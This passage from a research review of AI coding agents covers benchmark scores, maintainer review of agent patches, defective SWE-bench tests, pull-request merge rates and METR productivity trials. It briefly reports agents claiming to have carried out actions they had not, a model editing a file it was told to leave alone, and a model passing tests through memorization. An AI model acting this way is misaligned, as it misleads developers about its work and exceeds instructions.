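Changing the model affected success rates much more than changing the framework did. Success rates ranged from 15.1% to 66.6% across models in SWE-agent, and from 46.8% to 78.3% in OpenHands. The difference between frameworks also seemed to shrink as models improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands, a difference of 19.4 percentage points. The difference between the same two frameworks was 3.8 points for Claude 4 Sonnet. It was 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, although that comparison is between OpenHands and Sonar.

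In a third framework, EPAM-AI, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76.8% of the tasks, 10.2 points more than in SWE-agent. The framework could therefore still matter quite a lot with a good model, depending on which two frameworks a developer compares. The models also range from GPT-4 to ones more than two years newer, which makes the effect of the model look larger than it would to someone choosing between two current ones.

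Mehtiyev and Assunção also counted how often two agents got the same result on a task. The two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 93% of tasks, and pairs using Claude 4 Sonnet agreed on 85% to 88%. Pairs that used the same framework but different models agreed on 47% to 88%.

Some of that disagreement is unavoidable. If one agent solves 66.6% of the tasks and another solves 15.1%, they can agree on at most 48.5% of them, whatever framework they use. The 93% figure is stronger evidence that the model matters. If two agents with success rates of about 79% and 78% succeeded and failed independently, they would agree on only 67% of the tasks. Some tasks are easy or hard for every agent, which explains part of the gap between 67% and 93%, but agents with the same strong model clearly tend to fail on the same tasks. A developer whose agent has failed will probably gain more from trying a different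 model than from running the same model in another framework.

Long framework instructions had little effect on Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent's instructions were about 350 characters long, while OpenHands' were 5,602 and prescribed a detailed workflow. The model searched more in OpenHands and wrote more reproduction scripts in SWE-agent, but it did similar amounts of checking in both, with averages of 20.0 and 18.2 actions per attempt.

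### Bugs in the tools themselves

Researchers prepare and test the environments they use for benchmark runs. On a developer's own computer, the tool around the model can fail too. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues studied 3,864 bugs that users had reported in Claude Code, Codex and Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI. They collected closed reports from the tools' public repositories up to December 2025, removed duplicates and user errors, and classified the rest by hand.

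| Root cause | Share of bugs | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to other services | 21.4% | A service rejects a badly formed request |
| Configuration and setup | 15.9% | A setting or file path is wrong |
| User interface | 11.1% | The terminal ignores a key press |
| Operating system and environment | 10.5% | A command works in one shell but not another |
| Model behavior | 10.0% | The model ignores an explicit instruction |
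| Time and memory limits | 8.1% | A task runs out of time |
| Running commands | 6.8% | The tool misreads a command's arguments |
| Session and context | 6.5% | The tool loses information when it shortens the history |
| Handling files | 5.6% | The tool loses track of a file's changes |
| Permissions and security | 4.1% | The tool lacks access to a file |

Models may cause more than a tenth of failed tasks, even though model behavior accounts for only 10% of the bugs. Users tend to report problems that stop their work, and they often fix poor code themselves without reporting it. Zhang and colleagues also counted a model's wrong output as a bug only if the tool went wrong consistently. The share of bugs attributed to model behavior varied between tools, from 7% in Claude Code to 15% in Codex.

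A tool fault can easily look like a model fault. In one report, Codex displayed the text of a patch instead of applying it. A user who saw only that the file hadn't changed might conclude that the model couldn't fix the bug. Zhang and colleagues also found failures that began when the tool didn't show the model an error or the result of an earlier command, so the model continued with incorrect information about the project's state. For example, if a test run crashes and the tool doesn't report it, the model may treat a broken patch as finished.

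Conversely, in 45 of the reports, the system claimed to have carried out an action that it hadn't. A developer can often tell the two kinds of fault apart by checking whether the file changed and whether the command ran. If an edit never reached the file, rewording the request is unlikely to help, and the developer should first check the tool's settings, permissions and error log.

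## Passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

Benchmarks use tests to decide whether a patch is good enough, but tests can miss a flaw in a bad patch. They can also reject a good patch for lacking something the request didn't mention, as with the Django date field whose hidden test required the exact text "0-0-0".

The two errors partly cancel out in a benchmark score, which can hide how common they are. Suppose an agent writes patches for 100 tasks and 40 of the patches are good. Ten of the good patches fail the tests, and 20 of the 60 bad ones pass. The agent scores 50%, only 10 points above the true rate of 40%. But a developer who merged all 50 passing patches would merge 20 bad ones.

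### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review of an AI agent's work on 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours to fix, averaging 1.3 hours. Each human fix came with tests, which METR hid from the agent and used for scoring.

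The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic framework, passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, each for a different task, and judged that the project could merge none of them without substantial extra work. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a patch. For the four patches that had passed the tests, the estimates averaged 26 minutes, and none was below 15 minutes.

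| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The hidden tests check only what the code does, so they can't detect missing documentation or tests. These problems were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed, but only four patches passed, so the 25% in the top row is a single patch. All 15 patches had at least three of the five problems, so asking the agent to add documentation would not have made any of them ready.

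Working code can still leave a maintainer with more to look after. In one task, the issue requested a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several codes counts as one. The maintainer and the agent used the same basic method, but the maintainer counted the characters with a function the project already had, while the agent wrote a new helper. The agent also added checks on all three inputs, which the maintainer had left out.

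The review has clear weaknesses. METR's own staff did the judging, and they estimated repair times by comparing each patch with the human one, which METR calls very rough. Both projects have high standards for documentation and formatting, so a small company might accept some of these patches for an internal tool. METR notes that 26 minutes of repair is about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers needed, but the 1.3 hours is an average over all the tasks. If the four patches that passed were for shorter tasks, the repairs would have taken a larger share of the original time.

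### What maintainers would have merged

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four actual maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of them worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

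The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally would. METR didn't tell them which patches were AI-written, but it said that all of them had passed the tests, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which had been one of the most common problems in the earlier review. For the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that had failed the hidden tests.

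Reviewers don't always agree with one another, or with what a project decided years ago. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks on average. The maintainers would have merged the patches for about 21% of tasks, or roughly 31% after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even with this adjustment.

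The "half" is uncertain because it depends on a baseline from only 47 human patches. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate of such patches runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted share of passing patches that maintainers reject would be about a third at the lower end and slightly more than half at the upper end, so a substantial gap between passing the tests and being accepted remains throughout this range. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty in the baseline. The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches, since these were already part of their projects, which would make the baseline too high.

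The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Poor quality was common, but some patches also passed the tests without fixing the bug properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of these faulty fixes among its patches. With Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

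METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and couldn't revise it after feedback. When a human contributor's code ignores the project's conventions, a reviewer usually points it out and the contributor fixes it, and an agent could often do the same. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standard, and it warns against using the results to compare agents with people. The study measures how often a first attempt is ready to merge, which is the relevant figure for someone who plans to merge without reading the code.

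The stricter standard also shortens a model's 50% time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these tasks, the horizon falls from about 50 minutes when success means passing the tests to about 8 minutes when it means being accepted by maintainers. METR trusts the direction of this result more than the exact numbers, because SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths.

Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so current models may do better, but it is unclear whether they have closed the gap. Over the period METR studied, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the test pass rate. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

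### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. Those 138 tasks made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify. One of these tasks is in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. SWE-bench's filters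 were meant to remove tasks like this, but they didn't remove this one.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. A human patch to SymPy, the algebra library, fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

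OpenAI chose tasks that models failed, where unfair tests would be expected, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 tasks alone are 16.4% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, even though three developers had screened each task before it entered the set. OpenAI's audit could also find little about tests that are too weak, because that requires examining tasks that models pass, as METR did.

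METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair rejections. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible. METR didn't select these patches at random, and its maintainers reject many patches that work, so they would accept few of those that the tests reject unfairly. Also, a patch that fails a defective test may still be incorrect.

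If no model could solve the 82 defective tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Memorization can get a model past unfair tests. One task's tests required a Django parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

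OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and then audited that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly defective. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, which put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

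This audit covered both kinds of error. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions can make correct work fail. Other tasks had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. These figures may be too low because neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

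Models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 points. At least 10 points must come from broken tasks, which models passed because of weak tests, lucky guesses or memorization. OpenAI found less memorization on this benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified, so weak tests and guesses probably explain many of these passes.

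### How often projects merge agents' work

Public projects provide evidence that doesn't depend on a benchmark's tests. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,156 pull requests to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. The pull requests came from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers included only closed pull requests on which somebody other than the creator had commented or left a review. Projects merged 69.3% of them.

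For *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 Python projects and identified 9,428 by the same five agents. Projects merged 7,293 of these, or 77%, compared with about 85% of pull requests from people. The study groups the agents' work into 24 topics that a program derived from summaries of the pull requests. In a manual check of 100 pull requests, 87% were in the right group.

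It also divides each project's time with agents into four equal periods. The table compares the two studies on the main types of work.

| Type of work | Merge rate in Pinna and colleagues | Results in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 82.1% | High, generally 80% or more, with a gradual decline |
| Refactoring | 71.2% | Low in the first period, highest in the second, then lower |
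| New features | 66.1% | Roughly 60–80%, rising over time ("function implementation") |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% | No separate category |

Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Both studies found that projects merge documentation more readily than new features. Both started from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, so their findings don't fully confirm each other. Pinna and colleagues also found high acceptance rates for routine chores (84.0%) and low ones for tests (61.5%) and performance improvements (55.4%).

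Differences in merge rates between types of work shrank over time. In the last period Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, many of the 24 topics had merge rates between 60% and 75%. Projects may have become stricter about simple changes as they got used to agents, or they may have started giving agents harder work. The data can't separate these explanations.

Projects merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes, 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. That range of 37 percentage points is more than twice the gap in merge rates between documentation and bug fixes, although Pinna and colleagues call the type of work a dominant factor. The range may reflect differences in the projects and people that used each agent as much as differences between the agents themselves.

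### Why a merge rate is not a success rate

A merge rate counts only the pull requests that somebody chose to submit, so it depends partly on which tasks developers delegate to the agent. With the rates from Pinna and colleagues, a team that has an agent write 80 documentation changes and 20 bug fixes would see a merge rate of about 79%. With 20 documentation changes and 80 bug fixes, the same agent's rate would be about 69%.

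Changes to software licenses and to access tokens (the keys that let programs use a service) were the rarest topics in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' study, but they had some of the highest merge rates. The researchers attribute the high rates to the changes being small and contained. If developers give agents only the simplest changes in such sensitive areas, the rates don't show that agents can safely make the difficult ones.

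Projects also differ in how strict they are. In the raw counts, projects merged 5,451 of Codex's 6,057 pull requests (90%) and 166 of Claude Code's 219 (76%). The researchers then fitted a model in which the log-odds of a merge depend on the agent, the period and a separate adjustment for each repository:

log(p/(1 − p)) = constant + agent + period + repository

The repository term accounts for some projects being more willing to merge than others. With it included, the estimated merge rate in a typical repository was 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code. This reversed the order of their raw rates, although the difference was not statistically significant. Much of Codex's high raw rate apparently came from its use in repositories that merge more readily. Strictness also varied between projects in METR's study. The adjusted gap between passing the tests and passing review was about 18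 percentage points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing.

People may also repair the work before merging it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 merged pull requests written with Claude Code and found that 214 (45.1%) had changed between submission and merge. Of those, 102 received bug fixes, so about one in five of the merged pull requests had contained a bug that somebody noticed during review. The agent may have made some of these corrections after feedback, but all 475 pull requests count as successes in a merge rate either way.

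Two cases from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues show that a pull request's final status can be a poor measure of how well the assistant did. In a project called instructor, Devin edited a file that it shouldn't have touched. The maintainer told it to leave the file alone, and had to repeat the instruction when the next version still changed it. The project merged the pull request after several rounds, so it counts as a success. In another project, Kiln, a developer wrote that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". The developer closed that pull request unfinished after about five weeks, so it counts as a failure.

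Good work can remain unmerged for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) identifies 12 reasons why projects closed agents' bug fixes without merging them. Sometimes another pull request had already solved the problem, later changes to the code had made the fix unnecessary, or the maintainers closed it without an explanation. Maintainers rejected the fix as invalid in no more than 14.3% of any agent's unmerged pull requests.

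No simple correction can convert a merge rate into a success rate, because some of these biases raise the merge rate and others lower it. Agents look better because of repairs, careful delegation, and failed attempts that developers can delete without opening a pull request, and worse because of duplicate fixes and abandoned reviews. The upward biases are probably larger. Projects merged about 66% of agents' bug fixes in the data from Pinna and colleagues, while METR's maintainers would have accepted only about 21% of first attempts by models from roughly the same period. Different tasks and reviewers explain some of this difference, and METR's reviewers could also reject a patch without leaving a bug unfixed in their project.

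Merged work from agents doesn't seem to cause more bugs than merged work from people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 pull requests from each group by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain such a change in every period, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last period and was very small even then. The two groups weren't matched by type of work, so a larger share of documentation changes, which seldom cause bugs, could make either group look safer. The comparison also covers only work that passed review, so it provides little evidence about agents' work without review.

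### Keeping a codebase working through successive changes

Most benchmarks discard the code once they have scored it. In a real project, each change builds on the last, so a patch that passes its tests today can cause problems later. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could keep a codebase working through a series of changes.

Each of the 100 tasks in the paper consists of two versions of a Python project, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. The agents start from the older version and must develop it until it passes the newer version's tests. The tasks come from 68 repositories, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the published release has since grown to 226 tasks.

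Two agents, normally running on the same model, divide the work. An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes a short document with up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then runs the tests again and begins another round, up to 20 in total. Each round starts from the previous round's code, including its mistakes.

After each round, the researchers calculate a score, a, from the number of tests that pass. Let n₀ be the number that passed at the start, n the number that pass now and n* the number that pass in the newer human version:

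a = (n − n₀)/(n* − n₀) if n ≥ n₀, and a = (n − n₀)/n₀ if n < n₀

Suppose the old code passes 80 tests and the newer human version passes 100. An agent that reaches 90 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. If it then damages the code so badly that only 60 tests pass, its score falls to −0.25. The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱa(i) / Σ γⁱ, for i = 1 to N

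When γ is 1, every round counts equally. A larger γ gives more weight to later rounds. For example, one agent might score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three rounds, and another 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both average 0.6, but with γ = 2 the agent whose code deteriorates gets 0.51 and the one whose code improves gets 0.69.

The researchers tested 20 models from eight companies. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were larger among models released in 2026. The Claude Opus models did best. Most models passed all the target tests on fewer than half of the tasks.

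It was harder to avoid regressions, which are changes that make a previously passing test fail. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression at any point, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so on more than half.

This standard is severe, because a single broken test in any round counts against the whole task. An agent with an independent 13% chance of causing a regression in each round will get through ten rounds without one only about 25% of the time. With a 7% chance, it will do so about half the time. An agent can therefore score low even when most of its individual changes are harmless.

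The setup probably makes regressions more frequent than in ordinary use. The instructions barred both agents from running tests, so the programmer agent couldn't check whether it had broken anything before handing over its work. A developer who lets an agent run the project's tests after every edit should expect fewer regressions, at least in the code the tests cover.

EvoScore also mixes two abilities, meeting requirements and writing code that is easy to build on, so an agent can score higher just by being better at the first. To isolate the second, Chen and colleagues compared the models' code with human code on tasks the models had solved. On a check of formatting and naming conventions, code from 15 of the 20 models did better than the human code more often than it did worse. But all 20 did worse on a maintainability index, which takes into account how complicated the code's logic is.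 The models also changed fewer lines than the human developers, perhaps because they added only what the current requirement needed.

A more recent study, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), casts doubt on how much such measures matter. It distinguishes two ways an agent's change can burden the next task: the code may work but be poorly structured, or the change may leave tests failing. The study found no detectable burden from agents' code that had passed the earlier tests, and none of the code properties it measured predicted when the code would hinder the next task. Most of the burden came from failing tests carried over from one change to the next. Agents almost never repaired these failures, which accumulated as the work continued.

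This suggests that broken tests are a more urgent problem than poor code quality when an agent makes several changes in a row. If the third change breaks a test and nobody notices, the agent will probably leave it broken and build the fourth on top of it. METR's maintainers may still have been right to reject patches for poor quality, because they have to read and explain the code for years, and a series of benchmark tasks may be too short to show how much harder poor code makes that.

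## Measured speed and perceived speed

An assistant can write a patch that maintainers accept and still slow the developer down. The developer has to write the request, review and repair the result, and do the task by hand if the attempt fails. Suppose a task takes t minutes by hand, and requesting and reviewing an AI attempt takes m minutes. If the assistant succeeds with probability p and a failed attempt saves no work, the expected time with AI is m + (1 − p)t. Using the assistant therefore saves time on average only when p is greater than m/t. For a one-hour task with 20 minutes of requesting and reviewing, the assistant has to succeed more than a third of the time.

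Most developers don't know these numbers for their own work, so they usually judge the tool by whether it seems to make them faster. In a 2025 METR experiment, that impression was badly wrong.

### Sixteen developers in code they knew well

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that ran from February to June 2025. Its tools are now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent.

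The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They logged how long they worked on each issue, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

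Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more work done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having developers define each task before the coin flip and measuring only how long it took. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The main result is the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1

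Adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take, S was +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%), meaning that developers took longer when they could use AI. The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
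| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown comes from the developers' own time logs, yet they still believed at the end that AI had saved them 20% of their time. A log records how long a task took with AI, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. The trial could estimate this only by averaging over many randomly assigned tasks.

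The size of the slowdown depends on the method. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduced the 19% from METR's public data and also found a 24% increase in total hours. The 19% is closer to the effect on a typical task, while the 24% gives more weight to long tasks. A stricter method for small samples widened the interval around the 19% to between −0.2% and +41.6%, which just includes zero. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore fairly weak, but there is much stronger evidence that developers overestimated the benefit, because even the lower end of this interval is about 20 percentage points away from what they believed.

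### Why AI cost them time

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the tools' low reliability, and knowledge that nobody had written down. The comparisons behind these findings use small subsets of the 246 tasks, and the researchers call them speculative.

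Familiarity matters partly because it shortens the time the work takes by hand. Suppose requesting and reviewing the assistant's work takes 15 minutes, and the assistant succeeds half the time for newcomers and maintainers alike. When it fails, the developer does the task by hand. A newcomer who needs 80 minutes by hand would spend an average of 15 + 40 = 55 minutes with AI, saving 25 minutes. A maintainer who needs 10 minutes by hand would spend an average of 15 + 5 = 20 minutes with AI, twice as long.

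The trial's results fit this pattern. Before each task in the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with that type of work, and AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a repository, said the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said an agent had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

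The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

Optimism is on the list because developers were free not to use AI. If they had noticed it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the two groups of tasks would have taken about the same time. They probably kept using it because they believed it was helping.

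It is less clear why the developers believed AI made them faster. In the recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information when they used AI, and a somewhat larger share idle. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers accepted slower work because it was easier.

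Other developers also like tools that save them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers who use GitHub Copilot, reports that 86% were satisfied with the tool, while around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34.

### Tasks missing from the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026, covering 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

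Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR has a more serious reason to distrust the results. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withheld three of the five faster tasks from the study, the remaining seven would take 14 hours by hand and 12 with AI, and the study would measure a saving of 14%. If the developer withheld all five, it would measure no saving.

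The coin flip can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but they are no longer typical of the developer's work. The sample of developers also becomes less typical when some decline to take part. METR found it harder to recruit people because many didn't want to do half their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of them.

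Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. This makes the comparison unfair. Suppose three tasks would take one, one and four hours by hand, and one, one and two hours with AI. AI saves a third of the total time. But if developers never finish the four-hour task by hand, the average without AI falls from two hours to one, while the average with AI stays at 1 hour 20 minutes. AI then appears to increase the average time by 33%.

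Agents that run in the background cause a different measurement problem. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends five minutes on the request, works on something else for 55 minutes while the agent runs, and then reviews the result for ten minutes. The task now takes 17% longer from start to finish (70 minutes) but needs 75% less of the developer's time (15 minutes).

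The time a developer spends paying attention to a task is the better measure of the effort it takes, but it is hard to record when the developer keeps switching between several agents. If the other work in those 55 minutes was an AI-disallowed task, interruptions from the agent could also make that task take longer. The study would then count some of the time lost to using AI as time spent working without it.

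METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It also thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the true benefit. That seems right if the tasks developers withheld were ones AI would have sped up, but developers may have misjudged which tasks those were. In the first trial, they expected AI to save them time on tasks where, on average, it didn't.

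### New, unfamiliar and mature code

Trials in newer or less familiar code have usually found larger time savings. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, freelancers wrote a basic web server from scratch in JavaScript and could see the tests it had to pass. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that Google ran in the summer of 2024. Google randomly assigned 96 full-time engineers to work with or without three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code, and one that turns written instructions into code.

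All the engineers did the same task, which was to add a service that logs messages from a fictional product. They worked inside Google's codebase, starting from ten files and 474 lines of code that they hadn't seen before. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without. After adjusting for seniority and other differences, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, but the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect.

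| Trial | Code | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Small new program | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Google, 2024 | Unfamiliar files in a company codebase | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own large, mature projects | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Developers' own projects | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | Developers' own projects, more varied and often newer | −4% | −15% to +9% |

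The first three rows suggest that AI helps less as code becomes larger and more familiar, but the tools, developers and type of task also differed between trials. The last two rows don't fit this pattern. The new recruits came from a more diverse set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. That difference could easily be noise or result from which tasks people withheld.

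CAST, a software company, hosts a summary of research by Yegor Denisov-Blanch of Stanford that compares new and mature code more directly. The estimated productivity gain was up to 40% for simple tasks in new projects and 0–10% for complex tasks in existing ones. The analysis covers millions of changes by more than 100,000 engineers, but it is observational. This comparison also varies both task complexity and project age, so simple tasks might benefit more from AI even in an old codebase.

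Two other studies show that the age of the code can't be the whole explanation. Borg (2025) had developers add a feature to an existing Java web application in late 2024, and those who used AI took a median of 30.7% less time. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) gave industrial developers real robotics tasks with and without agents on two separate days, and reports that the agents' results were mostly worse. The one exception on both days was a task requiring highly repetitive code, which the developers already understood well. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor. Between the two days, the gap narrowed for code quality but mostly not for whether the code worked.

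None of these studies randomly assigned developers to familiar and unfamiliar code. The ratings from METR's first trial are still some of the most useful evidence on familiarity, because they compare tasks done by the same developers in the same projects. They suggest that developers will save the least time on work they could do almost from memory.

### Ranking tasks and estimating savings

To use AI well, it would often be enough for developers to know which tasks it will help with most, even if they don't know exactly how much time it will save. Becker and colleagues found that developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Misjudging every task by the same proportion doesn't lower the correlation, so someone who guessed exactly half the true time on every task would have a correlation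 of 1.

These correlations show that developers can tell long tasks from short ones, but not that they can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Nobody can check this task by task, because each developer does each task only once. Suppose two tasks take one and three hours with AI, and two similar tasks take two and four hours without it. AI may have cut two hours to one and four hours to three, helping both times. Or it may have cut four hours to one and stretched two hours to three, helping only once. The averages are the same either way. Lijo calculated that METR's early data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

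Groups of tasks can be compared, though. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD used data from the second trial to compare the tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour with the rest. AI reduced the time by about 12% on the first group and 5% on the second, compared with 6% overall.

So the developers may have some ability to rank tasks by how much AI will help. The evidence is thin, because TFD gives no margins of error and its one-hour cutoff was chosen after the data showed that higher cutoffs tended to produce larger differences. Developers can also only expect to save an hour on fairly long tasks, so the difference might just reflect AI helping more with long tasks.

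The developers' estimates of how much time AI saves look much worse. A 12% saving comes to an hour only if the task would take more than eight hours without AI. On a three-hour task, it is about 22 minutes. A developer who expects to save an hour on a three-hour task may be right to use AI for it but wrong about when it will be finished.

If developers can rank tasks even roughly, the ones they withheld from METR were probably ones on which AI helps more than average, which supports METR's view that its estimates are too low. TFD tried to adjust for this by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those with the largest measured benefits, which gave a speedup of about 20%. These assumptions were deliberately chosen to favor a large effect, so the result shows roughly how much the missing tasks could matter and isn't an estimate of the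 true speedup.

### What people report in surveys

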